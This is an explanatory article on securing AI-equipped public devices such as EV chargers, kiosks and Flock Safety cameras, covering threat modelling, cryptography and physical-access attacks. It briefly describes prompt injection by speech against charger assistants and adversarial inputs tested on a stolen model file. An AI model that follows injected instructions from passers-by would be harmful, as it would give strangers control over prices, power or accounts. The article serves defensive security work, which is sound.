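# Security of AI systems in public infrastructure such as charging stations and kiosks

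## What unattended public devices contain and where the AI sits

An unattended device is a machine in a public place that strangers use with no staff present. Examples include electric-vehicle chargers, ticket and ordering kiosks, and roadside cameras. These devices have long contained computers, and some now also contain AI or depend on AI that runs elsewhere. For example, a charger answers spoken questions, a camera recognises a wrongly parked car, and a scheduling program decides how much power each vehicle gets. Such a machine is secure if outsiders cannot take it over, copy what it holds, or use it to reach the drivers, payment systems and power grid connected to it.

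The operator is the organisation that runs a fleet of these devices. Often it neither built them nor owns the land they stand on. For example, a supermarket may own the car park, while one company makes the charger and another runs it and bills drivers. The operator uses a central system, the operator's platform, to control and update its devices and bill for their use.

### A fast charger from the outside in

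The public fast charger is the most complicated of these machines because it combines a payment terminal, a networked computer and industrial power equipment. According to *Electric Vehicle Supply Equipment (EVSE) Threat Model* (2024), a white paper from the charging industry association CharIN, fast chargers deliver 50 to 350 kilowatts, compared with 7 to 19 for the slower chargers common at homes and workplaces.

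The weatherproof enclosure need not hold all of the charger's parts. Munro, an engineering consultancy, reviewed a 2025 charger and judged that its slim post probably depends on a separate power cabinet elsewhere on the site. A screen on the front displays the price and the state of the battery, and on some models it runs advertisements. Behind the driver's menus there is commonly a second set for technicians, according to *Review of Electric Vehicle Charger Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Potential Impacts, and Defenses* (2022) from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Next to the screen, a reader accepts a bank card, a phone or a charging company's own contactless card, which ties the session to an account.

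The charging cable carries data as well as current. ElaadNL's *Test report Cyber security issues AC and DC charging stations* explains that the car and the fast charger exchange network messages through it to agree on the terms of the charge.

The "main computer" inside one of these devices is usually several computers. Sandia's researchers tested a dozen chargers by hand and found multiple circuit boards, linked by Ethernet, serial or analogue connections, with ports for maintenance staff. Each board that has a processor runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs its hardware. Firmware stays stored on the device when the power is off, so anyone who controls it regains control of the machine after every restart.

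One of those boards controls the power electronics, which convert the grid's alternating current into the direct current that charges a battery. This is operational technology, meaning computing that controls physical equipment. An error here, unlike one in a billing database, changes the power flowing through a cable that a member of the public is holding. CharIN notes that this voltage class was previously found only in industry, where qualified people handled it.

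The last component is the modem, which connects the charger to the operator's platform, usually over a mobile network. The platform collects session records and sends out new firmware, often using the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), a common language between chargers and platforms. The platform also connects to other systems, such as those of other charging companies and the electricity network. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, divides this system into four domains: the vehicle, the charger, the cloud or third-party operations, and the utility.

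### Kiosks and roadside cameras

A kiosk has much the same parts as a charging station, without the high voltage. It has a touchscreen, perhaps a microphone, loudspeaker and camera, a card reader, a printer, and a computer like those in office PCs or phones. A modem or network cable connects it to an operator's platform. Little of a kiosk counts as operational technology unless it opens a locker or a gate.

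A roadside camera is a sealed housing on a pole that contains a lens, an image sensor, a small processor, some storage, a modem and often an infrared lamp for night use. It has no screen, and the people it affects never touch it. They drive or walk through its view, and anything they carry or wear becomes part of its input. It usually outputs a number plate, a count or an alert, which a traffic system or an official then acts on.

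### Where the model runs and what it can set in motion

Developers normally train a model once, on large computers, and then run it many times on new input. Running it is called inference. Inference can happen locally, on the device itself, or remotely, on a server that receives the speech or image and returns an answer. A local model responds quickly and keeps working when the connection drops, but its file is stored in the unattended device, where a thief could break in and copy it. A remote model is safer from this kind of theft, but the device then depends on its connection, and recordings of the public leave the site.

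Many products split AI processing between the device and the cloud. In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the term "edge AI" for inference and decisions on or near the device where the data is generated. It notes that these systems often still rely on the cloud for updates, coordination or fallback. The Centre sorts edge AI into eight categories, each with a characteristic weakness. The examples in the table apply those categories to public devices.

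| Category | Example in or behind a public device | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rule-based systems | A temperature limit that stops a charging session | Someone alters the rule or its threshold |
| B. Search, planning and optimisation | Division of a site's power among its chargers | False input misleads the plan |
| C. Probabilistic reasoning | An estimate of wear drawn from several noisy sensors | Small biases add up without raising an alarm |
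| D. Classic machine learning | Fraud detection at a payment terminal | Theft or alteration of the model file |
| E. Computer vision | Number-plate or parking recognition | A pattern placed in the camera's view |
| F. Deep learning, non-generative | Speech recognition in a kiosk | Adversarial inputs (images, sounds or signals made to cause a wrong output) and flaws in the supporting software |
| G. Generative AI and small language models | A spoken assistant | Prompt injection (text or speech that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions) |
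| H. Reinforcement learning and autonomy | Software that repairs or reconfigures devices unprompted | Tampering, deceptive input and model compromise together, with immediate physical effects |

One charger can fall under most of these categories. An example is the RetailEdge, the charger that Munro reviewed, which the Seattle start-up Electric Era unveiled in October 2025. It stands in front of shops, delivers up to 400 kilowatts and has a 27-inch screen with two-way audio. According to GeekWire, its assistant can report the charging status, suggest how much charge the next destination requires, look up loyalty points and tell jokes. Munro adds that the assistant, HaloAI, runs partly on a graphics processor in the charger and partly in the cloud, and that it can talk a driver through reseating a plug that is not fully in.

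The uses described so far are conversational, but Electronic Specifier's *RetailEdge* article also says the company plans to allow purchases through the assistant. *AI brings predictive reliability to EV fast charging* (Froese, 2025) describes HaloAI as the layer that predicts faults, repairs some of them automatically and helps chargers adapt to changing load. The HaloAI name therefore covers both software that listens to strangers and software that acts on power equipment. A security reviewer would want to know whether anything a stranger says can pass from the first to the second, but neither Froese nor Munro addresses this. Both rely largely on what Electric Era says about its own product.

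Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, tried a more modest design in May 2025, when it installed a pillar with a touchscreen, microphone and loudspeaker at Berlin Brandenburg Airport. An assistant named Kiana, built on large language models, gave travel advice in nine languages. *AI assistant "Kiana"*, an article on the German technology site heise, reported that the system often understood a request only at the third attempt because of terminal noise, and that passengers had to strain to hear the replies. A railway employee stood beside the pillar only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. Kiana held just over 1,000 conversations in the period heise covered, at an airport that handles 70,000 to 95,000 passengers a day. Between 5 and 10 percent of users, perhaps 50 to 100 people, went on to buy a ticket.

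Passengers did not buy tickets from Kiana, which could only display a QR code leading to the railway's website or app. This limit did more for security than any filter on the conversation could, because payment took place on the passenger's own phone. A confused or manipulated assistant could give bad advice but could not tamper with a sale. heise does not report where the model ran.

Deutsche Bahn has been similarly restrained with the version it has since tested on its website. Its *Frequently asked questions about "Chatbot Kiana"* states that the assistant has no access to customer accounts. Its *Special Terms of Use for testing of the AI chatbot DB Kiana* forbid testers to attempt prompt injection, though this will not deter people willing to break the rules. In July 2026 the company announced that Kiana would reach the website and its DB Navigator app by the end of the year (Deutschlandfunk,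 *Bahn will bald in Echtzeit über Verspätungen, Zugausfälle, Gleiswechsel oder alternative Routen*, 2026).

Kiosks can also work without a remote model. The chip maker Qualcomm describes a retail kiosk, built on its processor, that handles speech and runs a language model on the device with no internet connection. This is a vendor's showcase, but it establishes that a talking kiosk doesn't have to send anyone's voice to a server.

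Image recognition tends to run locally because video takes a lot of bandwidth to transmit. Intel advertises a charging system from the hardware maker Innodisk in which on-site processors monitor the surroundings and detect parking violations. In the sheet, dated July 2025, Intel doesn't name a customer or say what happens after a detection. A warning on the screen would do little harm, but an automatic fine would give people a reason to deceive the camera, and the system's mistakes would cost other people money.

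The AI with the greatest physical effect is probably the program that schedules charging, which drivers never see. At a site with a 1,000-kilowatt grid connection, six 350-kilowatt chargers could together try to draw 2,100 kilowatts. The program has to set a limit for each charger that keeps the total within the connection's capacity, and revise the limits as batteries fill and cars leave. It may be simple arithmetic, an optimiser or a model that forecasts arrivals. It commonly runs in the operator's platform or in a controller on the site, and sends its limits straight to the power electronics. Where AI is connected to equipment in this way, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises a fallback that does not rely on the AI, such as an emergency stop or another independent safety control.

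Operators have also begun to put language models in the platform itself. AMPECO (2026), whose software more than 190 charging operators use, launched an agent in March that diagnoses failed sessions from their logs. On a typed request, the agent can also register new chargers or change prices across many locations. A person must confirm each consequential change before it takes effect, and the system logs every action. Inference is fully remote, so this is not strictly edge AI. The company planned to add autonomous "workers" later in the year to handle routine operations without human intervention, which fits the description of category H. By AMPECO's count, operators on the platform manage over 230,000 charge points. A misled agent with an operator's permissions could affect every device that operator runs, while a misled assistant in one charger affects one parking bay.

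### Keys, hashes and signatures

All these machines depend on files from elsewhere, such as new firmware, price lists and retrained models. A device therefore needs a way to tell a genuine file from a forged one, and cryptography provides the tools.

An encryption key is a long number, usually secret, that software combines with data so that only someone with the right key can read the result. Some schemes use the same key on both sides, while others use a pair of keys, a private one that its owner keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have.

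A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a model of several gigabytes to 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the model produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first. But a hash alone does not show who made the file, and an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the published hash.

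To sign a file digitally, the manufacturer computes its hash, processes the hash with a private key and sends the result along with the file. The device computes the hash again and uses the manufacturer's public key, typically installed at the factory, to check that the two agree. If they do, the holder of the private key issued exactly this file. The file may still contain flaws that were there when the manufacturer signed it, and if somebody steals the private key, a valid signature no longer shows that the file came from the manufacturer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing models, configuration files and the instructions that steer AI agents just as one would sign firmware, and encrypting a model so that a copy works only on the device it came from.

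Transport encryption protects data moving between two machines, such as a charger and its platform. The usual method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which prevents eavesdropping and detects changes made in transit. It does not protect data before it is sent or after it arrives, and it helps little if the device has not verified who is at the other end. CharIN therefore argues that chargers, vehicles, operators and vendors need digital certificates, and that someone must keep renewing them. A digital certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a named party.

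### How these devices differ from a server

Chargers and kiosks use the same cryptography as servers in a data centre, but they are built for strangers to use and don't stand behind locked doors. Some people will attack the data or the service, or steal the copper in the cables, as thieves have done at many installations in the Seattle area. CharIN concludes that chargers "cannot be fully physically secured", so their designers have to assume that someone will eventually break into the cabinet.

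Usually no one is present to notice an attacker tampering with a device. Even Kiana had an attendant for only thirty hours a week. Operators learn of trouble mostly through data the device sends, which may be unreliable if an attacker has altered the device. A machine that still works normally may have been under an attacker's control for months.

Thousands of these devices share the same hardware, firmware and often the same model file, so a flaw that an attacker finds by taking apart a second-hand unit probably exists in all of them. CharIN considers the compromise of a single charging station not critical, but the simultaneous compromise of thousands a matter of national security.

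Unattended public devices stay in use for years, perhaps decades for chargers, although CharIN finds that the industry still treats chargers as "build-and-forget" products. The steel cabinet ages slowly, but the software inside needs regular fixes from a company that may lose interest or go bankrupt. A language model installed in 2025 will also face attacks that nobody had thought of when it was trained.

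## Building a threat model for a public device

A threat model is a structured account of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could do so, and what the consequences would be. Its main use is deciding what to fix first. A public charger has far more possible weaknesses than anyone will pay to remove, and an operator who fixes them in the order they turn up will probably spend the budget on the wrong ones.

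The usual steps are to list the assets, diagram how data moves, identify the attackers, work out how each part could fail, and rank those failures. The steps are easier to follow when applied to a particular machine.

### The example charger

The example here is a hypothetical fast charger with ordinary parts. It delivers up to 150 kilowatts and has a card reader, a camera that recognises badly parked cars, a spoken assistant and a load scheduler. All the models run on the device. Four of these chargers share a 300-kilowatt grid connection at each site, and the scheduler divides that power among them within limits set by the operator's platform. The operator runs 5,000 identical units, each serving ten drivers a day for 25 minutes at a time.

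A session at full power delivers 150 × 25/60 = 62.5 kilowatt-hours. Real sessions deliver less because a battery charges more slowly as it fills. At an assumed price of €0.40 per kilowatt-hour, revenue is at most €25 per session, €250 per charger per day, and €1.25 million per day for the fleet's 50,000 sessions.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would hurt someone. In the example charger, the obvious assets are the driver's safety, card payments, the electricity and the charger's availability. The voice and camera recordings and the model files are also assets. The easiest to overlook is the secret the charger uses to identify itself to the operator's platform. It has little resale value, but anyone who holds it can pose as the charger.

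A first list like this is rarely complete. The seven requirements in *A Threat Model of High-Power Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Carroll, Dindelbeck and colleagues, 2022), written at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, are a good check. They cover human safety and the environment, the electricity supply, the transport system, the vehicles, personal privacy, the integrity of transactions, and company secrets.

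The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, in which shapes represent components, data stores and outside parties, and arrows show what passes between them. Carroll and colleagues added a second diagram for electric power, because a charger moves both data and power. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The receiving part needs to check whatever crosses a boundary.

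The example charger has trust boundaries at the microphone and camera, the charging cable, the card reader, the modem and the cabinet door. Another lies inside the charger, between the assistant, which takes input from strangers, and the scheduler, which controls power. If both run on the same computer with the same permissions, nothing enforces that boundary.

Drawing the diagram also helps when the manufacturer, operator and site owner are separate companies. CharIN intends its threat model to reveal the parts that everyone assumes someone else is securing.

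### Four kinds of attacker

CharIN's model assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can intercept and alter any message. This assumption is sound for designing a protocol but less helpful for setting priorities, because real attackers differ in what they want and how much work they will do to get it.

Some attackers only want a laugh. In April 2025, pedestrian-crossing buttons in several Silicon Valley cities, including Palo Alto, began to play AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead of the spoken messages that help blind people cross. The pranksters changed only the audio, not the traffic lights, and probably got in with a factory password that nobody had changed. Palo Alto switched off the voice messages until it could repair the buttons, so the prank harmed the people who relied on them. On the example charger, the same prank would use the loudspeaker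 and the screen.

Thieves put in more effort. According to an FBI alert of February 2026, criminals used malware to make US cash machines dispense cash in more than 700 cases in 2025, with losses above $20 million, or roughly $28,000 a case. That was more than a third of the about 1,900 cases the FBI had learned of since 2020. The thieves often opened the machine with a generic key that fits many units, then installed the malware on the computer inside. A charger holds no banknotes, but thieves can target the copper in its cables, its card reader and its electricity, which can be billed to someone else.

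State intelligence services may want the device to keep working so they can spy through it. *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD), reports that at least one Russian service has been systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. NL Times' *Netherlands summons Russian ambassador over Russia's hacking of military supply routes* (2026) reports that these were private security cameras and that only a small number stood on Dutch military routes. The purpose was to watch military transport and, in Ukraine, to identify troops for targeting (The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*).

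Security Affairs' *Dutch Intelligence Warns Russia Uses Hacked IP Cameras for Military Espionage* describes operators who scanned the internet for cameras and broke into those with default passwords, outdated firmware or factory settings. This took little skill, and new passwords and current firmware would have prevented it. But owners of shop cameras, or of chargers whose cameras overlook a motorway, have little reason to think of a foreign army as an attacker.

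Insiders can attack a device through access they already have. Early in 2022, chargers on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg stopped working, and some displayed political messages. Rosseti, the Russian grid company that ran them, blamed a Ukrainian supplier that had kept remote access to the units. Whether the supplier or someone else used that access, the operator's mistake was leaving it in place. CharIN includes a scenario based on this incident, in which an attacker breaks into a vendor that has such a backdoor, and advises operators to find and remove backdoors. It also warns that an outsider could become an insider by setting up a seemingly legitimate charging company and joining the network as a partner.

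Excessive access is a more everyday problem in kiosks. *Securing a Semi-Attended Self-Service Kiosk* (Harachka, 2021) assessed machines that sell cinema tickets, books and food in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Most of the critical weaknesses came from giving users and software too many privileges, and from how staff reached administrator functions. Harachka proposed separate access levels for different groups, and short-lived codes from an authenticator app for staff.

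AI reduces the effort and expertise that several of these attackers need. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in July 2026 that adversaries can use it for "faster, more adaptive and more frequent attacks", though it put no figure on the change. In the Dutch case, image-recognition software searched the stolen footage for military vehicles, so the Russian service did not need a person to watch every feed. For a charger that will stand in a car park for ten years or more, tedium and the need for a specialist are therefore poor reasons to drop a threat from the model.

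### Going through the ways each part can fail

With the diagram and the attackers settled, the modeller takes each component and each arrow in turn and looks for ways it could fail. The most common checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its six letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing is posing as someone else, as when a fake platform sends the charger commands.
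- Tampering is unauthorised alteration, for instance of a power limit or a meter reading.
- Repudiation is denying an action afterwards. If the charger keeps no reliable log, nobody can settle a dispute over a bill.
- Information disclosure is a leak, such as a copy of the assistant's voice recordings.
- Denial of service stops legitimate use, whether by jamming the modem or by cutting the cable.
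- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights one should not have, as when a driver gets into the technicians' menu.

STRIDE is general, so the result depends heavily on what the people applying it know. Two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, help fill gaps in their knowledge.

EMB3D is a threat model for embedded devices, meaning computers built into other equipment. The user selects a device's properties, and the catalogue lists the known threats for each one. For example, a maintenance port on the circuit board is listed with the threat of firmware and data extraction. Each threat has a maturity level, from theoretical to observed in real attacks (Hahn, Cyprus et al., 2024, *The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices*). Countermeasures are grouped into three tiers by how hard they are to build. They must be part of the device itself, so a manufacturer can't satisfy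 EMB3D by telling customers to isolate the product on their network. This requirement suits public chargers because their owners often have no network engineer.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of work, much of it about language models and AI agents, and a move to monthly releases. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, two ATLAS categories have no counterpart in ordinary security models, namely the attacker's level of access to the model and the preparation of an attack away from the target.

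A stranger at the example charger can only talk to the assistant and watch how it reacts. Someone who has copied the model file from a stolen unit can test thousands of sounds or images at home, unseen, and then return with one that works.

### The threat table

The table lists the main results for the example charger. A real table would have many more rows, but these ten cover the parts that make this charger different from a petrol pump.

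| Asset | Route | Attacker | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret that identifies the charger to the platform | Opening the cabinet and reading the storage | Thief, state service | The attacker poses as this charger, or as any charger if all share the secret | A different key in each unit, inside a protected chip |
| Driver's safety | False commands to the power electronics | Insider, state service | Damage to the car or injury | Hardware limits on voltage, current and temperature that software cannot change |
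| Site's power supply | False readings sent to the load scheduler | Insider, state service | The site's breaker trips and four chargers stop | A fixed ceiling in a separate controller |
| Card payments | A tampered card reader | Thief | Stolen card data | A reader that encrypts card data itself and detects opening |
| Assistant's answers | Prompt injection by speech | Prankster | Offensive replies or false prices | No permission to change prices, power or accounts |
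| Screen and loudspeaker | An unchanged factory password | Prankster, thief | Fake messages or fraudulent payment codes | A unique password per unit and signed content |
| Camera and voice recordings | A login exposed to the internet | State service | Covert surveillance of the site | No public login, short storage times |
| Model files | Copying from a stolen unit | Thief, state service | Misleading inputs that work on all 5,000 units | Encryption tied to the device, and little power for any single recognition |
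| Fleet's availability | A supplier's leftover remote access | Insider | All chargers stop at once | Access that the operator grants, logs and can withdraw |
| Cable | Cutting | Thief | One charger out of service | Marked cables, lighting, an alarm |

### Ranking by consequence

The table doesn't rank the threats yet, and STRIDE can't rank them because it sorts threats by kind and doesn't measure how much harm they do. The charging industry and the Pacific Northwest laboratory both ran into this problem and solved it differently.

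CharIN kept STRIDE and added severity scores. It wrote a short scenario for each threat and rated the scenario from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, using a method from Idaho National Laboratory. The criteria are the level of impact, its magnitude, its duration, the effort of recovery, safety, costs, spread beyond the charger or vehicle, and damage to confidence in the industry. The severity score is the unweighted average of the eight ratings. For example, physical tampering with a charger's power electronics is rated 1, 5, 5, 4, 2, 3, 5 and 3, which gives a score of 3.5. The highest score in CharIN's summary is 4, for changing power settings through an exposed management console.

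Scores make it possible to compare very different threats, but a plain average can rank a deadly attack below billing fraud. An attack that scored 5 for safety and 0 for everything else would average 0.625, while CharIN gives 1.75 to billing a charging session to somebody else with a cloned card. No operator would knowingly choose that ranking, so safety needs its own rule outside the average.

The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. CharIN scores the breach of a cloud host at 3.375 in its summary but 3.00 in its appendix. It treats the rankings as a baseline for others to adapt and concedes that the method has no clear way to score an attacker who gets in and lies dormant for months.

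Carroll and colleagues also started with ordinary STRIDE, but found the results unsatisfactory because each consequence stopped at the edge of the component under study. The analysis could show that a controller would misbehave, but not that this might leave trucks uncharged or disturb the electricity supply. They therefore reversed the order, first listing the effects on electricity and transport that they cared about and dropping every consequence they could not connect to one of them. They then searched the diagrams for threats that could cause the remaining consequences. They also dropped any threat that would exist without charging infrastructure, and repeated the cycle until another round produced no new explanations.

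This left eight consequences, from stolen electricity to bodily injury. For each, Carroll and colleagues recorded what the attacker would gain and which threats could cause it, and they marked most of the threats as remote or local. They treat remote attacks, which need only internet access, as the greater risk.

For a single operator, the consequence-first method is the better way to begin because it produces a shorter list and a manager can follow the reason for each item. The list depends on who writes the consequences. The laboratory focused on the grid and transport, so its consequences would exclude a prank on a talking kiosk. The operator of the example charger should add covert surveillance and public embarrassment. The operator can then sort the remaining items by CharIN's scores, but anything that could injure a driver should go first, whatever its average score.

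CharIN gives most physical attacks the lowest non-zero score for level of impact, and Carroll and colleagues rank local attacks below remote ones. This is fair when the damage stays in the cabinet that someone opened, but both methods can underrate attacks whose damage spreads further.

### Why a shared secret changes the order

Suppose thieves cut the cables of 100 example chargers in a year and each is out of service for a week. At €250 per charger per day, the operator loses 100 × 7 × €250 = €175,000, not counting repairs. Suppose also that one skilled attacker opens one charger that year, copies the secret it uses to identify itself to the platform, and uses that secret to keep the charger offline for a week.

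If every charger has its own secret, the loss from the second attack is 7 × €250 = €1,750, a hundredth of the loss from cable thefts, and the attack belongs near the bottom of the list. If all chargers use the same secret, the same attacker can attack the whole fleet with the same effort. The loss is then 5,000 × €1,750 = €8.75 million, fifty times the loss from cable thefts. Even if the operator replaced the secret everywhere within a day, the loss would be €1.25 million.

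A large fleet also gives the attacker more chances to obtain the secret. Suppose an operator has 5,000 chargers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being opened by someone who can extract its secret. With separate secrets, the operator should expect about five compromised units a year. With a shared secret, opening any one charger compromises the whole fleet, and the probability of that happening within a year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. The operator should therefore expect the whole fleet to be compromised eventually.

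Averaging scores obscures most of the difference between an attack on one charger and an attack on a whole fleet. CharIN gives an average of 1.5 to an attacker who uses a physical connection to load malware or alter a charger's settings, with a score of 1 for level of impact. Raising that score to 5 for an attack that reaches the whole fleet lifts the average only to 2.0. The other criteria would rise somewhat too, but a 5,000-fold increase in scale would still add only a point or two to the average.

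The multiplication applies in full only if the secret works from a distance. A maintenance password that works only at the cabinet forces the attacker to visit each charger, as the cash-machine thieves had to do with their generic key. Some of what the units share isn't secret, either. A thief gains nothing by copying the public key for checking signatures, for instance. MITRE's EMB3D makes the same distinction in its *Properties List*, which links a shared key for checking firmware to the threat that someone extracts it, but links firmware signed with a private key only to the threat of a faulty check.

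The model file is harder to protect. The operator can give each of the 5,000 chargers its own key but is unlikely to train 5,000 different models, so an input that fools one charger will probably fool them all. Encrypting the file makes it harder to copy but doesn't fix this weakness. The remedy is to limit the actions a fooled model can trigger.

### Four questions about one device

A small operator may never draw a full diagram. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security offers a "1 device" exercise for such organisations, which larger ones can use as a check. The organisation chooses one real device that uses AI and answers four questions about it.

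The first question is which decisions the device makes on its own. The example charger decides how to divide the site's power, whether a car is badly parked, and what to say to drivers.

The second question is which inputs influence those decisions. Speech and images come from anyone who walks past, and the operator cannot identify these people. The driver's car reports the state of its battery, the meter reports power, and the platform sends limits and prices. None of these inputs should be trusted without a check.

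The third question is what happens if the device fails or someone compromises it. A confused assistant is a nuisance, and a wrong parking detection is an irritation, or an injustice if it automatically leads to a fine. A misled scheduler could overload the connection and shut down four chargers. If the fleet shares a secret, a compromise could affect 5,000 chargers, with possible effects on the power grid, which a later section covers.

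The last question is what still works when the AI fails or can no longer be trusted. Printed instructions and a telephone number can replace the assistant, and the charger can do without parking detection for a while. The scheduler needs a safe state, a condition the device falls back to when its inputs, software or connection cannot be trusted. Here that could be an equal split of the site's 300 kilowatts among its four chargers, or 75 kilowatts each. A 25-minute session would then take up to 50 minutes, which is inconvenient but safe. A separate controller has to enforce this limit, because a faulty or compromised scheduler could otherwise lift it.

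The Centre advises strengthening checks and monitoring where inputs are weak, and prioritising safety mechanisms, network separation and human override where consequences are severe and the fallback is poor. For the example charger, the separate power controller and the individual keys therefore come before any work on how the assistant responds to people, even though passers-by will attack the assistant most often.

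## Physical access to the device and its model

An attacker who can reach an unattended device can start with the parts the manufacturer built for its technicians. A service button or hidden menu lets technicians into a machine whose screen or connection has failed, and it may switch on a maintenance mode with its own wireless network. If that mode needs no password, or accepts the same one on every unit, anyone who finds the button or menu may be able to get in. USB sockets are also a risk because a device the size of a memory stick can imitate a keyboard and enter commands. The charging plug carries data too, and a later section covers it with other network attacks.

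An attacker who opens the cover can reach the debugging ports, which engineers use to load software and inspect memory during development. A port that the factory left active often gives complete control of the processor. The attacker can also remove a memory card and read it in a laptop, or use soldering equipment to remove and read a chip fixed to the board. This storage holds the firmware, the logs, perhaps recordings of the public, and often the keys with which the device identifies itself. It usually also holds the model as a file in a standard format, so a copy will run on another computer with little extra work.

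### The Flock Safety cameras

The best-documented example is Flock Safety, a US company whose cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can search for number plates. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* reports that Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities in August 2026, by the company's own count. Some of the AI runs on the camera, which detects vehicles, people, bicycles and plate-like shapes and crops the images. Flock's servers appear to read the plate and identify the vehicle's make and colour.

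Security researcher Jon Gaines sent Flock Safety his findings on its devices early in 2025. In May, the company published *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), which lists four weaknesses: an active debugging interface, hard-coded passwords, hard-coded connection details and code stored without encryption. Flock rated all four as low in severity and saw no need to fix the deployed cameras immediately, though it promised updates and better factory settings. It reasoned that the cameras hang on poles above normal reach, and that someone who got to one would find no footage because the camera keeps images only briefly after sending them.

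Gaines (2025) published the full paper, *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, on 5 November. He counted 45 vulnerabilities in number-plate cameras, gunshot detectors and the AI computers that support them, all bought second-hand. Twenty-two had CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* summarises a video in which Gaines and the YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated some of the vulnerabilities. A service button on the back led to full control of the camera, the USB ports were exposed, and the storage held unencrypted images, some apparently left over from factory tests. Getting in took less than 30 seconds, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*.

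Flock Safety (2025) replied the next day that exploiting the flaws would require physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge" of its internal hardware. It told customers they did not need to do anything.

In December the news site 404 Media reported in *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, a model that follows and zooms in on people, were open to the internet without a login. Anyone could view the live picture, download 30 days of video and change settings without touching the cameras. The reporter stood at a crossroads in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Jordan had discovered the exposure and told Gaines, and the two passed the details to 404 Media, which checked many of them.

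The following March, in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, the company's security chief, Castaldo (2026), blamed a mobile carrier for moving a few cameras from a private network to the public one, which exposed an interface meant for technicians. He denied that this allowed anyone to control a camera or alter recordings, which contradicts 404 Media's account of the settings. Flock has since added a login and a check for such network changes. Castaldo conceded that Gaines's findings were legitimate but called them all low in severity, and he said the unit Gaines tested had never been deployed or received its updates. In *Trust Me, Bro*, the critic Van Pelt replied that Flock named no scoring method for its "low" rating.

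The missing login matters more than the carrier's mistake. The interface had no login because Flock expected its user to be standing at the camera. That was its only protection, and it was lost when the network changed.

In September 2026 a collective calling itself stegan0gram went further than Gaines. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, reports that the group took down a camera mounted above a road, copied nearly all of its storage and found a key on the device that decrypted thousands of recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* reports 27,321 clips, each a second or two long, totaling between seven and fifteen hours. Logs covering about 21 days recorded some 50,200 vehicles and 1.6 million images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

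Flock called the removal illegal and said nobody had reported the flaws through its official channels. On the day the findings appeared, two members of Congress announced a bill that would tie highway funding to limits on such cameras (Constantin, 2026, *Why just destroy them*).

Flock had meanwhile hired the security firm Bishop Fox to test its hardware, software and cloud. In September, *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) announced that Flock had fixed the critical and high findings and that outsiders had verified the fixes. Flock did not publish the findings with the summary. Three days later, according to *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026), Flock's lawyers wrote that someone had used an exposed access key to take confidential data from its systems. This incident was separate from the stolen camera. By December, around 300 local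 and state governments had cancelled or declined to renew contracts that year, though the public anger was mostly about surveillance and police misuse and much less about weak encryption.

### How much protection a pole gives

Some of the claims in Flock's defence held up better than others. The claim that a thief would find no footage was wrong for the camera that stegan0gram took. Castaldo's objection to Gaines's test doesn't apply to this camera, because it had been in use above a road.

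Physical access to the hardware is easy to get. Gaines bought his devices, and Engadget mentions hundreds of reports of vandalised or cut-down cameras. Townhall's *Hackers Reveal the Terrifying Truth About the Flock Surveillance State* (2026) quotes a narrower count by the Guardian of at least 33 attacks in 23 states with an explicit message against surveillance. The cameras are also easy to find. A researcher used a flaw in Flock's website to build a public map of 335,701 locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down*. That is nearly three times the number of cameras Flock says it has in service, and the difference is unexplained.

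Inside knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle once someone publishes it. Gaines published his results, and stegan0gram said it was publishing its method so that others could copy it. Some of the attacks didn't require touching the device. Privacy Guides describes cameras that would join any wireless network with a familiar name when their mobile signal failed, and would also connect to a fake mobile mast. An attacker on the pavement could exploit both, however high the pole.

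The need for physical access limits how many devices an attacker can control. Stealing each camera takes a ladder, a night and the risk of arrest, so nobody will seize 120,000 of them this way. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* that a former Secret Service cybercrime expert concluded the theft did not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network. But the need for physical access does very little to stop one attacker from learning how all the cameras work.

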